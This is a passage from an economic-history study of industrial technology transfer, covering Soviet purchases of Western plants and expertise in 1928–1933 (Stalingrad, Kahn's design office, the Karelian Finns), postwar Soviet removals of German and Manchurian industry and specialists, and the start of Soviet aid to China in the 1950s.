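The oil and gas result may not carry over to a newer industry. Refineries mostly use established processes, and experienced contractors have built many of them. A plant using a process that has never run commercially is closer to the cases where Teece found the highest elasticities, and its owner should be more cautious about assuming that finishing sooner will recover the added cost.

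### Applying the estimates to a schedule

The copy in the earlier example takes 57 months: 9 for search and negotiation, 30 for design, delivery and construction, and 18 for start-up. Suppose the 30-month stage costs $160 million and the owner wants full output six months sooner. The engineers think the stage would take at least 15 months, and φ is again 0.5. If the project is already well run, Teece's formula implies that shortening the stage from 30 months to 24 would add 40 percent, or about $63 million, to its cost. If the project is more like the average one in the oil and gas sample, cutting the same six months could save about $38 million. The difference of roughly $100 million between the two cases comes entirely from how well the project was run initially.

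The owner can find out which case applies by marking on the schedule the weeks when the work that sets the finish date was progressing and the weeks when it was waiting. If eight of the 30 months were spent waiting for approvals and late deliveries, the owner should try to reduce that waiting first. Overtime and extra crews make sense only for the remaining time. The estimated minimum time may also be too long, because engineers may base it on how their own firm has always worked. If another firm has built the same plant in 14 months, an estimated minimum of 15 months is wrong.

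The formula doesn't apply to the 18 months of start-up, because extra money speeds up operators' learning much less than it speeds up construction. Records from similar plants are a better basis for estimating start-up time, though they vary widely between, say, Soviet chemical works and recent chip factories. Saving six months may still cost less in start-up than in construction. Sending 40 operators to work in the supplier's plant for half a year, at $10,000 a month each, would cost $2.4 million. If the alternative is to spend $63 million on faster construction, the training is worth trying even with only a one-in-ten chance of saving as much time.

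## Buying plants and hiring their engineers: the Soviet Union, 1928–1933

The Soviet Union began its First Five-Year Plan in 1928, aiming to turn a farming country into an industrial one, but it had few engineers who had run a mass-production plant. In the 1920s it had granted concessions that let foreign firms operate businesses on its territory. After 1928 the government closed these concessions, in some cases by force, and signed technical assistance contracts instead (US Office of Technology Assessment, *Western Technology in the Soviet Union*, 1979). Under these contracts, foreign firms sold designs, equipment and their engineers' time for a limited period, and owned no part of the finished plant. American firms alone provided about $250 million of this assistance between 1928 and 1934, equal to 1.2 percent of Soviet GDP in 1928 (Markevich and Santavirta, *The Effect of Western Technology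 on Soviet Industrial Development*, 2025).

### What the contracts bought

A large contract could cover drawings, equipment, foreign engineers on site and training abroad for Soviet staff, as the Ford Motor Company's agreement of May 1929 did. According to American Heritage's *How America Helped Build the Soviet Machine*, Ford agreed to supply detailed construction plans and equipment for plants that would make 100,000 cars and trucks a year, and the two sides exchanged several hundred foremen and engineers. The Soviet side also promised to buy Ford vehicles, but took fewer than half of them. Ford lost money on paper, but it was changing to a new engine, and the deal let it sell $3 million of equipment that it would otherwise have scrapped.

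The United States did not recognise the Soviet government until 1933, so the Soviet side did business there through a company, the Amtorg Trading Corporation in New York. Amtorg's representatives visited Detroit in 1928 to discuss car production, and the company signed contracts on behalf of the Supreme Economic Council, which ran Soviet industry.

The Soviet Union had to pay for much of this in foreign currency, which it earned by exporting timber, oil and grain while the Depression was shrinking its markets. The shortage of foreign currency affected training as well as equipment. The new Stalingrad tractor plant meant to send 82 engineers and workers to America but sent only 36. Those who went received $187 a month, while their families drew part of their Soviet pay. The trainees had to report every six months and work at the plant for one to three years afterwards. In October 1930 the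 Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, cut foreign travel for every department.

This was probably a false economy. Some of the plant's imported milling machines cost more than $27,000 each, enough to pay one trainee's allowance for 12 years.

### Kahn's design office in Moscow

Albert Kahn's Detroit firm had designed Ford's River Rouge works. It took on its first Soviet commission, the Stalingrad plant, in the spring of 1929, according to RealClearHistory's *This Architect Built Detroit ... and Industrial USSR* (2020). A much larger contract followed. Time's *Art: Architects to Russia* reported that Amtorg had hired the firm for two years as consulting architects to the industrial programme, and that some 1,500 Soviet architects and engineers would prepare plans under its supervision.

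Kahn sent 25 people to Moscow, where they found one blueprint machine and a shortage of pencils and drafting boards. According to Time's *Art: Industry's Architect*, they spent six months compiling a Russian-English technical dictionary. The article credits them with 521 factories in two years and with training some 4,000 Soviet engineers and apprentices. A University of Michigan article puts the totals at more than 500 factories and 3,000 staff.

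Twenty-five people could not have designed 521 factories one by one, so they relied on standard layouts, detailed drawings and specifications, which designers could combine and adjust for local conditions. A designer who needed a longer machine shop could repeat a standard section of the building and recalculate only the parts affected by the site. The Soviet staff learned the system by using it, and the Americans also taught evening courses. Preparing the drawings was worthwhile because so many people used them, as in Bessen's model.

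The contract ended in 1932, when the Soviet side wanted to pay Kahn in roubles. By then the Soviets had the drawings and people who could use them, and Kahn's firm estimated that these people went on to build thousands more factories. But the drawings were mostly of buildings, which are among the easier parts of a factory to copy.

### Stalingrad: a plant built in eleven months

Soviet planners first wanted the Stalingrad plant to make 10,000 tractors a year. In December 1928 they stopped work on the foundations and raised the target to 40,000, to be built to an American model, the International 15-30. No American firm would take on the whole design, so several shared it. Kahn's firm designed the buildings for three main shops, while specialists handled the foundry, forge, presses and furnaces. Two Soviet engineers helped with the forge and foundry designs in the United States, where they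 could also study working tractor plants. The first drawings reached the Soviet Union in English with no list of building materials, and Soviet staff had to work out the details.

Production was originally due to start at the end of 1931. In July 1929 the Politburo brought the date forward by a year, and in November, before the walls were complete, it raised the target to 50,000 tractors a year. American engineers said they could not guarantee the dates, and the Soviet construction organisation also doubted they could be met. The authorities dismissed the organisation's deputy director and gave the construction work to the plant's own building department, which had never done anything similar. John Calder, a steel erector from Detroit, took charge of the site.

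The buildings went up quickly. Calder's crews finished the foundry in 191 days, against an American estimate of 375, and the machine and assembly shop in 264 days instead of 345. When the site had only 15 of the 200 glaziers it needed, brigades of young Communists put in the windows at around 20 degrees below zero. The whole job took eleven months. Soviet newspapers celebrated Calder's part in it, according to *An American Inspection Tour of the Soviet First Five Year Plan, 1931* (Carmody, 2021), a memoir by an American editor who toured the new plants.

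The machinery arrived much more slowly. In April 1930 some machines were three months late, and officials had recorded shipments by the tonne rather than by item, so they could not tell which machines were missing. The plant opened in June anyway, in time for a Party congress. Stalin (1930), in *Tractor Works, Stalingrad*, congratulated the workers on the 50,000 tractors they were to produce a year.

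| Date | State of the plant | Output |
|---|---|---|
| May 1930 | About a quarter of the equipment on site | Workers start making parts by hand |
| June 1930 | Official opening | Management had ordered 25 hand-made tractors and stopped after four |
| July–September 1930 | Tools short, foundry and forge often idle | About 40 tractors, against a plan of 2,000 |
| December 1930 | Over 90 percent of main-shop equipment installed, tool and repair shops still short | Far below the planned rate |
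| 1931 | Frequent breakdowns and stoppages | 59 percent of the year's tractor plan |
| April 1932 | Management reports that it has reached the designed rate | 144 tractors a day |
| 1932 as a whole | Equipment already badly worn | Total output up 66 percent, but only 72 percent of plan |

The figure for the summer of 1930 comes from *Factory Troubles in Russia*, a newspaper report in the Papers Past archive. According to the report, each of those tractors broke down after about seventy hours of work.

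At 144 tractors a day, the plant would need 347 working days to make 50,000, so it first reached its rated capacity 22 months after opening. Its output for 1932 as a whole shows that it could not yet sustain that rate, so start-up took longer than 22 months.

### Why the tractors did not come

Late equipment explains much of the failure in 1930. But nearly all the main machinery was in place by that December, so the poor results of 1931 must have had other causes.

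One problem was the neglect of the tool and repair shops. A mass-production plant needs these early because they make the cutters, dies and fixtures that the other shops use. At Stalingrad, managers had the tool shop make tractor parts by hand for the congress, which ruined many of its fine tools. The forge and foundry then stood idle for lack of tools, and when the forge started, 80 percent of its output was scrap. The hand-made tractors had unhardened crankshafts.

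The operators were also inexperienced, as four-fifths of the workforce had spent less than a year in industry. The plant had tried to fill its shops with workers from other factories, but those factories sent their worst people, and about half of them had to leave at once. Poor food and housing drove others away. Of one draft of 7,000 workers, only 1,909 were at the plant in April 1931. The families who stayed shared one small bathhouse, and sewage in the water supply caused an epidemic.

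Inexperience led to frequent breakdowns. In eight months the plant's 3,000 machine tools broke down 6,000 times. Some of the expensive milling machines failed because the plant had no rags for wiping off oil. The director put the cost of repairs at 750,000 roubles a year, but specialists at an industrial newspaper estimated 4.5 million or more. Managers rarely held anyone responsible. The director told his shops to keep up the pace and argued that more scrap at the beginning would mean better work later.

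Steel was a problem from the start. The plant needed 260 shapes and sizes, but the local steelworks accepted orders for only 103. Some of the steel it delivered was so poor that pressing it risked breaking the dies. Other steel came in the wrong size, and cutting it down tied up the repair shop's lathes, which were needed for mending machines.

Each of these faults could stop the assembly line, because the plant kept almost no parts in reserve. One American who had spent years at Ford estimated that the line ran for about a third of working time. When the supply of one part failed, everyone rushed to the department responsible for it and neglected the others, which made another stoppage more likely.

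More than 300 Americans were at the plant in May 1930, so expertise was available. But management had hired them before their machines arrived, and about 200 had nothing to do. Some Soviet engineers resented them, and managers moved them from one department to another. In the foundry, an American foreman named McLean sat idle until a new Soviet head of the shop put him to work. The scrap rate then fell from 65–75 percent to 10–19 percent. Since McLean was already at the foundry, much of the improvement probably came from letting him teach.

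The training abroad was poorly matched to the plant's needs. Most of the 36 trainees studied machining, assembly and toolmaking. Only one was a foundryman and one a smith, although casting and forging produced the most scrap. The trainees were also due back in 1931, in time for the original opening date but too late for the new one.

The early opening therefore saved less time than it seemed to. The Politburo had brought production forward by about 18 months, from the end of 1931 to June 1930, but the plant did not report reaching its designed rate until April 1932, four months after it was first meant to open. It made tractors in the meantime, and the operators gained practice. But the country spent scarce dollars on idle engineers and on machines that the plant's own annual report described as astonishingly worn for their age. The steel and housing problems would probably have delayed a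 later start too, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay and waste was due to haste alone.

### Was the next plant quicker?

Calder's next job was a tractor plant at Chelyabinsk in the Urals, with a planned capacity of 50,000 tractors a year. More of the designers were Soviet this time. A design bureau in Detroit had 40 Soviet and 14 American staff, according to the historian Lennart Samuelson, cited in Military Review's *"Tankograd". How the USSR tracked vehicle forge was born*. Work on the site began in July 1930. When Carmody visited a year later, no steel had arrived and the project had made no progress for months. Calder, who had built the Stalingrad plant at record speed, could do little without materials, and he went to Moscow to ask for another assignment.

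Chelyabinsk started production in June 1933, nearly three years after work began, and made 40 tractors in its first month, as Commercial Motor reported. Stalingrad had needed about three months to make that many. But Chelyabinsk's managers expected to make only 2,000 tractors in the first year and 6,000 in the second, or 12 percent of capacity. This was a much slower increase than at Stalingrad, which was making 144 a day before the end of its second year. Chelyabinsk was also making a different product, a crawler tractor copied from the American company Caterpillar.

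The Ford-assisted works at Nizhny Novgorod, later called Gorky, started more gradually. While builders worked on the main factory, workers at assembly plants there and in Moscow put together imported Ford parts, so they could learn to assemble a vehicle before they had to make its parts. When assembly began in February 1930, Soviet officials sent the Ford supervisor on holiday to the Black Sea for two months, until they were sure the plants could run without him.

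Construction of the main factory was no faster than elsewhere. Two Soviet organisations argued over who should build it until August 1930, and orders for trained workers went unmet, according to the sources used in *Building the "Soviet Detroit"* (1990). American engineers who worked in the country blamed the very high labour turnover on the search for food and better housing. Builders finished the factory in November 1931, and production began in January 1932, more than two and a half years after the contract. The experience gained at Stalingrad did not solve the later projects' problems with unreliable steel supplies and labour turnover.

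### Magnitogorsk

The steelworks at Magnitogorsk in the Urals was larger than any of these plants. Its planners modelled it on the works at Gary, Indiana, and wanted eight giant blast furnaces, with coke ovens, steel furnaces and rolling mills to match. Arthur G. McKee & Company of Cleveland was the main foreign contractor, but another American firm, Koppers, built the coke plant, a German firm built the rolling mill, and Soviet organisations supervised the steel furnaces, transport and water supply. Relations on the site were so difficult that McKee's acting chief there, Ray Stack, quit and went home in 1931.

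By the end of the First Five-Year Plan, the work was so late that planners moved its schedules to the end of the second. Single units could reach capacity within a year or two of trouble, but the system around them took far longer. John Scott, an American welder at Magnitogorsk, wrote that a mill for rolling steel blocks broke down often in 1934 but could handle all the steel it received from the furnaces by 1935. Another rolling mill went from running inefficiently to full capacity over the same period. Scott estimated that in 1938 the wider regional scheme, which linked the Urals works to Siberian coal, was still producing only about 45 percent of its planned output.

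### The Finns in the Karelian forests

None of these cases shows how much the foreigners themselves added, because nobody can observe the same plant without them. Markevich and Santavirta found a better test in Soviet Karelia, a timber region on the Finnish border. Between 1931 and 1933 its government recruited more than 5,000 workers of Finnish origin from the United States and Canada on two-year contracts. Many were lumberjacks, and others mechanics, drivers or carpenters. They brought tractors, trucks, saws and axes, and could lend dollars to a fund that bought machinery.

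They also taught. A team of expert loggers toured the camps, and a typical course for foremen had about 200 hours of theory and 600 hours of practice. By the end of 1935 about 500 people had qualified as junior forestry managers.

Markevich and Santavirta collected the accounts of 384 wood-processing enterprises for years between 1925 and 1938. Some were in Karelia, and others were in the neighbouring Northern Region, which received no North American Finns. They counted an enterprise as exposed to the programme if officials had settled Finns within 15 kilometres of it, and then estimated:

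log(output per worker) = enterprise effect + year effect + β × exposure after 1932 + controls

The enterprise effect removes lasting differences between enterprises, and the year effect removes changes that affected all of them. The controls include distance to forced-labour camps and differences between the two regions' plans. The estimate of β was 0.48, which means exposure raised output per worker by about 62 percent (e^0.48 ≈ 1.62).

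Officials might have sent the Finns to enterprises that were about to improve anyway. The two groups did not show significantly different trends before the Finns arrived, although the accounts for 1929 to 1931 are missing. Markevich and Santavirta also checked this by using the secret police's objections to foreigners in certain areas, such as the land around a canal that prisoners were building. These objections affected where the Finns settled but had no obvious connection with how well a sawmill was run. This method gave a larger but less precise estimate of the effect, roughly 90 to 100 percent.

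The gains appeared in 1933 and lasted to 1938, by which time most of the Finns had left or fallen victim to Stalin's purges. The Finns had never made up more than 8 percent of the industry's workforce, so their labour alone cannot account for a rise of that size. Local workers must have learned something, kept the equipment running, or both.

The effect depended heavily on the learners' literacy and language. It was 39 percent in districts with average literacy and about 94 percent where literacy was 11 percentage points higher. Karelian is close to Finnish, but few local Russians knew Finnish. Where literacy was average and nobody spoke Finnish or a related language, the estimated effect was about zero. This is strong evidence that absorptive capacity matters, including the ability to understand the teacher.

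The study cannot separate the effects of training, machines and better organisation, since they arrived together. It is also unclear whether the programme helped Karelian industry as a whole, because the estimate for all industries was unstable and other Karelian enterprises may have lost resources for a time. Forestry also started from a very low level, and better axes and saws are easier to adopt than a tractor assembly line. Stalingrad had one American foreman for every 20 to 30 Soviet workers, similar to the share of Finns in Karelian industry, so the proportion of foreigners does not explain the difference in results. But Karelia had an existing industry, long practical courses and, in many places, a common language.

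### How much of it was Western?

Antony Sutton's *Western Technology and Soviet Economic Development 1930 to 1945* (1971) makes the strongest claim for Soviet dependence on Western technology. Sutton searched for technologies of Soviet origin and found only two major ones from those years, a synthetic rubber and a type of boiler, along with a handful of lesser designs such as several aircraft and a machine gun. In his view, the rest came from the West. The Office of Technology Assessment, which drew on Sutton's work, likewise attributed most of the growth in Soviet industrial output up to 1941 to the Western plants of 1928–1933 and their expansion.

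The economist Michael Dohan objected to this kind of reasoning when reviewing Sutton's earlier volume, *Western Technology and Soviet Economic Development, 1917 to 1930*. He valued the data and agreed that Soviet innovation and investment in the 1920s rested almost entirely on Western technology. But he thought the evidence did not support Sutton's conclusion that Western help was the most important source of economic growth. Sutton had counted the sectors that received some foreign help and found that they made up 90 to 98 percent of the economy. This method counts a sector with one foreign consultant as much as one with fifty imported factories. Dohan suggested instead measuring the output or investment that involved Western help. He also suggested that the large purchases could be read as evidence that a backward socialist economy could speed up the transfer and absorption of technology.

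Sutton is convincing on where the designs came from. Even Soviet adaptation often meant copying. The Soviets built the Caterpillar tractor as the Stalinets without paying royalties to its American owner, and from 1934 a factory in Karelia made the Canadian axe as the "Onegan". Decades later the Soviet Union was again buying complete Western plants, especially for chemicals.

But the origin of a factory's design is a poor guide to how much it will produce. The Stalingrad plant made about 13 tractors a month in the summer of 1930 and reported making 144 a day in April 1932, with the same American design. In between, its equipment arrived, its workers gained experience and its managers learned to use the specialists they had. Americans contributed to that change, as McLean's foundry shows, but Soviet workers and managers had to do most of the learning. Soviet designers also learned enough to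 reuse Kahn's drawings without his help, and by the 1950s the Soviet Union was supplying industrial designs to China.

### The foreigners leave

Most foreign engineers had left by 1932. Foreign currency was short, many contracts had run out, and Soviet staff were ready to take over some of the work. At Stalingrad the number of foreigners fell from 300 in the spring of 1930 to 184 in September 1931 and 147 at the start of 1933. Engineers returning from training in America took charge of the plant's most important sections. In Karelia many foreigners left because housing and food were poor and officials made it hard to change jobs. About 300 had left by the end of 1932 and another 2,000 by the end of 1935.

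The foreigners who stayed were in growing danger. Around 1936 and 1937 the authorities began to accuse foreign engineers of obstruction, and the purges reached the Finns in Karelia. The Soviet officials who had organised the transfers suffered too. Valery Mezhlauk, who had met Henry Ford during the negotiations of 1929, was executed in 1938. Grigory Ordzhonikidze, the head of Soviet industry who had driven the construction of the new plants, killed himself in 1937 after a quarrel with Stalin.

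## Taking plants and specialists by force: Soviet removals from Germany after 1945

Less than ten years after the purges, the Soviet Union was again acquiring foreign factories on a large scale. This time it took them as reparations and war booty from its occupation zone in eastern Germany and from Manchuria, the part of north-east China that Japan had industrialised. It also took specialists. Because it needed no licence or seller's consent, it could skip most of the search and negotiation that begin an ordinary transfer. But it still had to transport the equipment home, rebuild the plants and learn to run them.

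### Dismantling, shipping and rebuilding

Soviet officials began a removal by finding out what the plant contained. According to Zhao's dissertation on Manchuria's industry, Soviet officers there arrested the Japanese executives who ran heavy industry and made them sign over its assets, with a catalogue covering 72 enterprises and 150 affiliated companies. In Germany, dismantling teams could take orders directly from Moscow and ignore local Soviet officials. The CIA's *Dismantling of the Leuna Plant, Merseburg, Germany*, an unevaluated intelligence report, describes an officer removing equipment from a chemical works while its general manager was under orders to restart the plant as soon as possible.

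The Soviet occupation authorities put hundreds of thousands of people to work on dismantling in 1945 and 1946, sometimes under brutal conditions, according to the ZZF, a historical research centre in Potsdam.

In July 1945 two American officials toured Berlin's factories, docks and rail yards for Edwin Pauley, the US representative on the Allied reparations commission. Pauley sent their report to President Truman with a letter, *The Representative on the Allied Commission on Reparations (Pauley) to the President*. The officials found that crews emptied plants completely instead of choosing the best machines. One electrical works had lost almost everything on its two lower floors, and a wagon was taking away the office furniture. Machinery filled a dock area 1.4 miles long. At one station 200 to 300 machine tools stood beside four flat cars, and men were loading the tools by hand.

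The crews had wrapped motors and bright metal parts in oiled paper, which the officials thought would not protect them outdoors for long. The officials also saw no sign that anyone had greased the running parts. A lathe with rust on its guideways may still turn, but it no longer cuts accurately. Railway delays made rust more likely. Soviet track is wider than German track, so workers had to move each load to different wagons at the Polish–Soviet border. According to Inventing Europe's *Factories on rails*, the trains waiting there that summer formed a queue 100 kilometres long.

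Reassembly caused further losses. In *Technological reparations in the aftermath of World War II*, a review of a book by the historian Douglas O'Reagan, Cassidy (2019) notes that many of the buildings shipped to the Soviet Union were never rebuilt because nobody had the blueprints. A dismantled plant arrives in thousands of crates, and without drawings, engineers have to work out which motor drives which pump and how deep the foundations must go. A missing valve can hold up everything connected to it. There is no reliable total for the equipment that rusted, went missing or stayed in its crates.

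### How much the Soviet Union took from Germany

The number of dismantled plants is disputed. The historian Jochen Laufer, using Soviet records, counted 3,472 by May 1947. Siegfried Wenzel, a former East German planner, put the number at 2,000 to 2,400, arguing that the Soviet list evidently included plants in the eastern territories that had passed to Poland. Arbeitsgruppe Alternative Wirtschaftspolitik, a group of German economists, cites both figures. The lower range is the better estimate for what is now eastern Germany, though the higher figure may be closer to the number of plants the Soviet Union had to transport and rebuild.

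The share of capacity removed is more informative than the number of plants, because a sawmill and a steelworks each count as one plant. According to his publisher, Aufbau Verlage, the historian Rainer Karlsch estimates that dismantling removed about a third of industrial capacity in the east, compared with 3 to 5 percent in the western zones. Some industries lost much more. Of the capacity that had survived the war undamaged, the Soviet zone lost 80 percent in motor vehicles, 66 percent in optics and 50 percent in chemicals, according to Inventing Europe.

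Soviet industry gained less capacity than Germany lost, because some of the equipment never ran again. Ritschl and Vonyó (2014), in *The roots of economic failure*, compared output and productivity in the two parts of Germany and found that the loss of equipment alone cannot explain why the east had fallen behind by 1950.

### Manchuria

Soviet troops entered Manchuria in August 1945 and found its industry largely intact. Most of the removals took place in the last three months of the year. At the Anshan steelworks, 80 Soviet technicians directed 8,000 Japanese and Chinese workers, who took the plant apart in 40 days. Trucks carried the equipment to the port of Dalian, and shipping it to Vladivostok took another month.

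Crews did not always take everything. They left the older machine tools at one arsenal in Mukden (now Shenyang) and cleared out the newer arsenal almost completely. They also concentrated on generators, transformers and electric motors, and the loss of one essential item often stopped a whole plant. Zhao compares several estimates of the damage:

| Who made the estimate | Total | What it covers |
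|---|---|---|
| American mission led by Pauley, 1946 | $895 million | Damage to Manchurian industry |
| Former Japanese executives and experts, working for a Chinese inquiry, 1946–47 | $1,236 million | The same, with many more chemical plants and mines visited |
| Chinese Communists | $353 million | $190 million of Soviet removals, with most of the rest lost in the civil war |
| Soviet newspaper *Izvestia*, 1947 | $95 million | Equipment taken by the Soviet Union |

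The two inquiries at the top of the table give fairly close estimates of lost capacity: 71 and 60 percent for electric power, 80 and 68 percent for metalworking, and 50 and 54 percent for cement. Much of the gap between the American and Soviet totals may come from accounting. Zhao suggests that the Soviets wrote off as much as 80 to 90 percent of the equipment's value for age and wear. Without that write-off, the Soviet total of $95 million would be $475 million to $950 million.

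The totals also measure different things. If a crew takes a $1 million generator from a $10 million cement works, the recipient gains a used generator, but the former owner loses the output of the whole works. According to a 1946 newspaper report in Papers Past, Pauley believed the Soviet Union had gained only small benefits, which equipment from Japan could easily have supplied.

The Soviet Union may have had aims in Manchuria besides gaining equipment. At a hydroelectric station on the Korean border, Soviet crews removed the generating equipment that served Manchuria and left the equipment that served Korea, where the Soviet Union expected a friendly government. Zhao concludes that Stalin wanted to keep a possible enemy from having heavy industry next to Soviet territory, while other historians put more weight on rebuilding the Soviet economy. If Zhao is right, the removals partly succeeded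 even when the machines rusted in Vladivostok, so Manchuria is a poor test of whether a plant can work again after being moved. After the Communists took power in China, the Soviet Union helped them rebuild the Anshan works.

### Why some plants stayed in Germany

By 1946 Soviet policy in Germany had begun to change. In September, according to a CIA report, about 130 plants became Soviet state property and passed to Soviet-owned companies, which ran them in place. A 1948 Swedish commentary in Svensk Tidskrift explained the change as a way to avoid losses and damage on the long journey east. The companies' output went to the Soviet military administration and did not count towards the reparations Germany owed.

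A plant that stays in place keeps its operators, suppliers and routines, so the new owner receives finished goods without having to restart production elsewhere. But Soviet workers learn little from a factory in Saxony. Leaving plants in Germany therefore suited the Soviet Union's immediate need for locomotives and fertiliser better than it suited any aim of learning to make them at home.

It was less suitable for weapons, which the Allies had forbidden Germany to make. Stalin had at first set up special design offices in eastern Germany where specialists could continue their work, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *Operation Ossawakim*. In late 1946 the four occupying powers agreed to inspect one another's zones for arms production. The same CIA report links this decision to a third wave of dismantling, which came after Soviet officials had promised that the second would be the last.

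### The deportation of October 1946

On the night of 21 October 1946, Soviet forces took about 2,300 German experts and their families to waiting trains, according to *Serving Two Dictators* (Mick, 2010). Other estimates are closer to 2,500. About 3,000 experts went to the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1947, most of them against their will. Nearly all had technical training, but only a minority had degrees.

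Officials had been planning the operation for months. A government decree of April 1946 called for more than 1,000 aviation specialists to move in October to plants near Moscow and at Kuibyshev on the Volga, according to the website Aviation of World War II. Other specialists went to the ministries for armaments and communications equipment. In September, a second decree ordered the removal of hardware from German military plants, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *German A-4 team in Moscow*.

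The German experts received high salaries and good housing by Soviet standards, but could not change jobs or leave the country. The authorities kept them away from Soviet society and, as far as possible, from Soviet research. The Germans answered questions, reconstructed German designs and wrote proposals, while separate Soviet teams often worked on the same problems. German group leaders could rarely influence targets or resources unless a powerful Soviet official supported them.

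At first many of the German specialists worked hard because they thought that finishing early would get them home. When they completed a project, they received a bonus and a new target. By 1949 they had realized that finishing their work would not get them home, and many leading scientists refused new responsibilities. Helmut Gröttrup, who led the rocket specialists, declined to work on an anti-aircraft system, as did most of his group. Those who agreed to work on it returned home several years after the last of those who refused.

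Managers could punish absence, and sometimes did, but Mick points out that they could not tell whether an engineer had run out of ideas or was withholding them. Isolation also made the experts less useful, since they could not keep up with research elsewhere. Leading scientists knew too much about recent Soviet work to be sent home immediately, so the authorities held them for one to five years after their projects had ended. Most of the Germans returned during the 1950s.

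### Cameras, cars, engines and rockets

The Carl Zeiss optical works in Jena lost both machines and people. American troops reached Jena first and took dozens of Zeiss managers and scientists west before handing the area to the Soviet army. From the autumn of 1946, Soviet crews removed most of the remaining machinery, and a few hundred specialists went with it. Many of them worked at factory no. 393, the optical works at Krasnogorsk near Moscow. Its director, dissatisfied with the German group's results, blamed "reactionary elements" and reorganised the group. However, Mick found that managers broke up German teams only to improve productivity, never for political reasons. Mixed teams probably also gave Soviet staff a better chance to learn.

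The Arsenal works in Kiev received the tooling for Zeiss's Contax camera and made close copies of the camera until the 1980s. Soviet factories already made lenses and cameras, so they had workers who could use the tools. The skills that remained in Jena helped Zeiss rebuild its works there. By the 1980s, Zeiss was asking East German spies for memory-chip technology.

With the Opel Kadett, the Soviet Union mainly wanted a product. It claimed the small pre-war car as reparations, although Opel's main factory was in the American zone. Accounts differ on how much of the original tooling reached Moscow. German engineers in the Soviet zone helped recreate missing drawings and prepare tools for a four-door body. The first cars, renamed Moskvich, left a Moscow factory in December 1946, about 19 months after Germany's surrender. The factory had assembled cars since 1930, at first from Ford parts,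 so its managers already had some experience. It made the Kadett design with modest changes until 1956, when a Soviet-designed model replaced it.

For aircraft engines, the most important things to move were people and unfinished designs. Ferdinand Brandner, an Austrian engineer, led work at Kuibyshev on a turboprop, a gas turbine engine that drives a propeller. He imposed a strict working regime that many colleagues resented, hoping that results would earn the group's return. In December 1949 the director of their factory, no. 2, complained that the key experts had stopped making suggestions. The project still led to the NK-12, one of the most powerful turboprops ever built, under the Soviet chief designer Nikolai Kuznetsov. The Germans and Austrians had worked in a factory that built and tested engines, alongside Soviet engineers who could carry on without them.

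The rocket specialists had less opportunity to pass on their skills. Most of them ended up on Gorodomlia, an island in a lake between Moscow and Leningrad. They helped reconstruct the German V-2, but Soviet engineers built the rockets, and Gröttrup's more ambitious designs were never built. The first Soviet-built copy flew successfully in October 1948, two years after the deportation.

### What the Western Allies got from documents

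The other occupying powers also wanted German technology but relied less on moving factories. According to Cassidy's summary of O'Reagan's comparison of the four powers, the Americans concentrated on documents, the British on investigations by industry, and the French on placing their own people in German institutes. The Soviet Union used German plants and laboratories where they stood and moved some of them, along with their staff.

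The American programme screened about 3 billion pages and selected tens of millions for processing, according to O'Reagan. Many of the microfilm reels went unread because they had no index, and much of the technology was already known. American engineers made better use of the German technology in aerospace and chemicals, where the United States had strong industries of its own. For rockets, it had also hired the Germans who did the work.

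The British tried to write better reports. O'Reagan's *British Postwar Scientific Exploitation, Intellectual Property Law, and Tacit Knowledge* describes how officials put competing firms on the same investigating team, so that each would notice if another left something out. The officials sent the reports to public libraries across the country. American officials admired the results, and the Soviet government bought every report, at an estimated cost of more than $400,000 a year.

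British firms were less satisfied. The textile company Courtaulds sent a team to a German plant at Dormagen, but found that only the technicians there could provide what it needed to build a new plant. The chemical manufacturers' association complained that much of the know-how was "impossible to put into words". These firms had a commercial motive for saying so, since a visit gave them knowledge that their competitors could not read in a library. But by October 1946 the Board of Trade, the ministry responsible for the programme, agreed that the reports were not enough for a new user to set up and operate a process. Officials had begun in July 1946 to allow longer visits by individual firms, although this meant giving up the principle that the whole industry should benefit.

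French officials had doubted from the start that specialists would be much use away from their usual surroundings, and expected them to become "practically sterile" if moved. They sent students to German laboratories and factories and brought German experts to French firms for visits. O'Reagan judged this more successful than the American and British reports, according to the Consortium for History of Science, Technology and Medicine (2021). The comparison relies on the judgements of officials and firms at the time, and nobody measured the extra output from each method.

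### Did force save time?

Force certainly gave the Soviet Union quicker access. It took about 70 days to dismantle the Anshan plant and ship it to Vladivostok, by which time an ordinary buyer might still have been negotiating with the owners. Whether force also brought full output sooner is much less certain. In the earlier example of a 57-month transfer, seizing a complete plant would remove the nine months of search and negotiation, and perhaps another ten for making the equipment. If engineers without drawings then needed an extra year for reassembly, and start-up without the supplier's help took six months longer, the net gain would be only about one month.

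Comparing the two groups of German rocket engineers gives a rough idea of how cooperation affected their later work. According to Mick, Gröttrup had better working conditions and more influence in 1946 than Wernher von Braun, who led the group in the United States. Von Braun kept his group together, continued building rockets and became far more successful. But the Americans had also obtained most of the leading engineers and later spent heavily on rockets, so coercion does not explain all of the difference.

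Soviet rocketry still advanced even though the Soviets wasted Gröttrup's group. The Soviet engineers who built the V-2 copy had to find Soviet materials, train suppliers and correct the faults themselves, and they came to understand the rocket well enough to replace it. When a Soviet rocket launched the first satellite in October 1957, Gröttrup had been back in Germany for almost four years.

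## Training the operators before the teachers leave: Soviet-aided plants in China

In the 1950s, as the last German specialists were going home, the Soviet Union sent its own engineers to China. The two countries signed an alliance treaty in February 1950, and Soviet-designed factories became central to China's First Five-Year Plan of 1953–1957. When Soviet help stopped abruptly in 1960, some plants had received machines and training, some only machines, and others had yet to receive either. Comparing the plants' later records allows researchers to estimate how much training added beyond the machines alone, which was not possible in the Karelian study.

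### The 156 Projects

China and the Soviet Union agreed on 50 projects at first, another 91 in May 1953 and another 15 in October 1954. The total of 156 gave the programme its name, although the two governments later changed the list. Giorcelli and Li (2026), in *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, count 139 approved projects, while Heblich, Seror and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial clusters in the long run*, count 149.

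A typical project was a cluster of about nine plants, each copying a particular Soviet one. The whole programme cost $80 billion in 2020 prices, equal to 45.7 percent of China's GDP in 1949. The Soviet Union gave no grants but lent China about $2.9 billion in the same prices, a tenth of what the Chinese had asked for.

A plant that received all the aid in the agreement got Soviet drawings, Soviet machinery and a team of experts, who were expected to stay about three years. The experts helped choose the site, directed construction and then trained the staff. Engineers took classes in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and supervisors learned scheduling and statistical quality control. Much of the supervisors' course came from the American "scientific management" that Soviet planners had adopted in the early 1930s. The experts also taught routines, such as having workers inspect their machines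 at the end of a shift and hand them over in good condition so that the next shift could start immediately.

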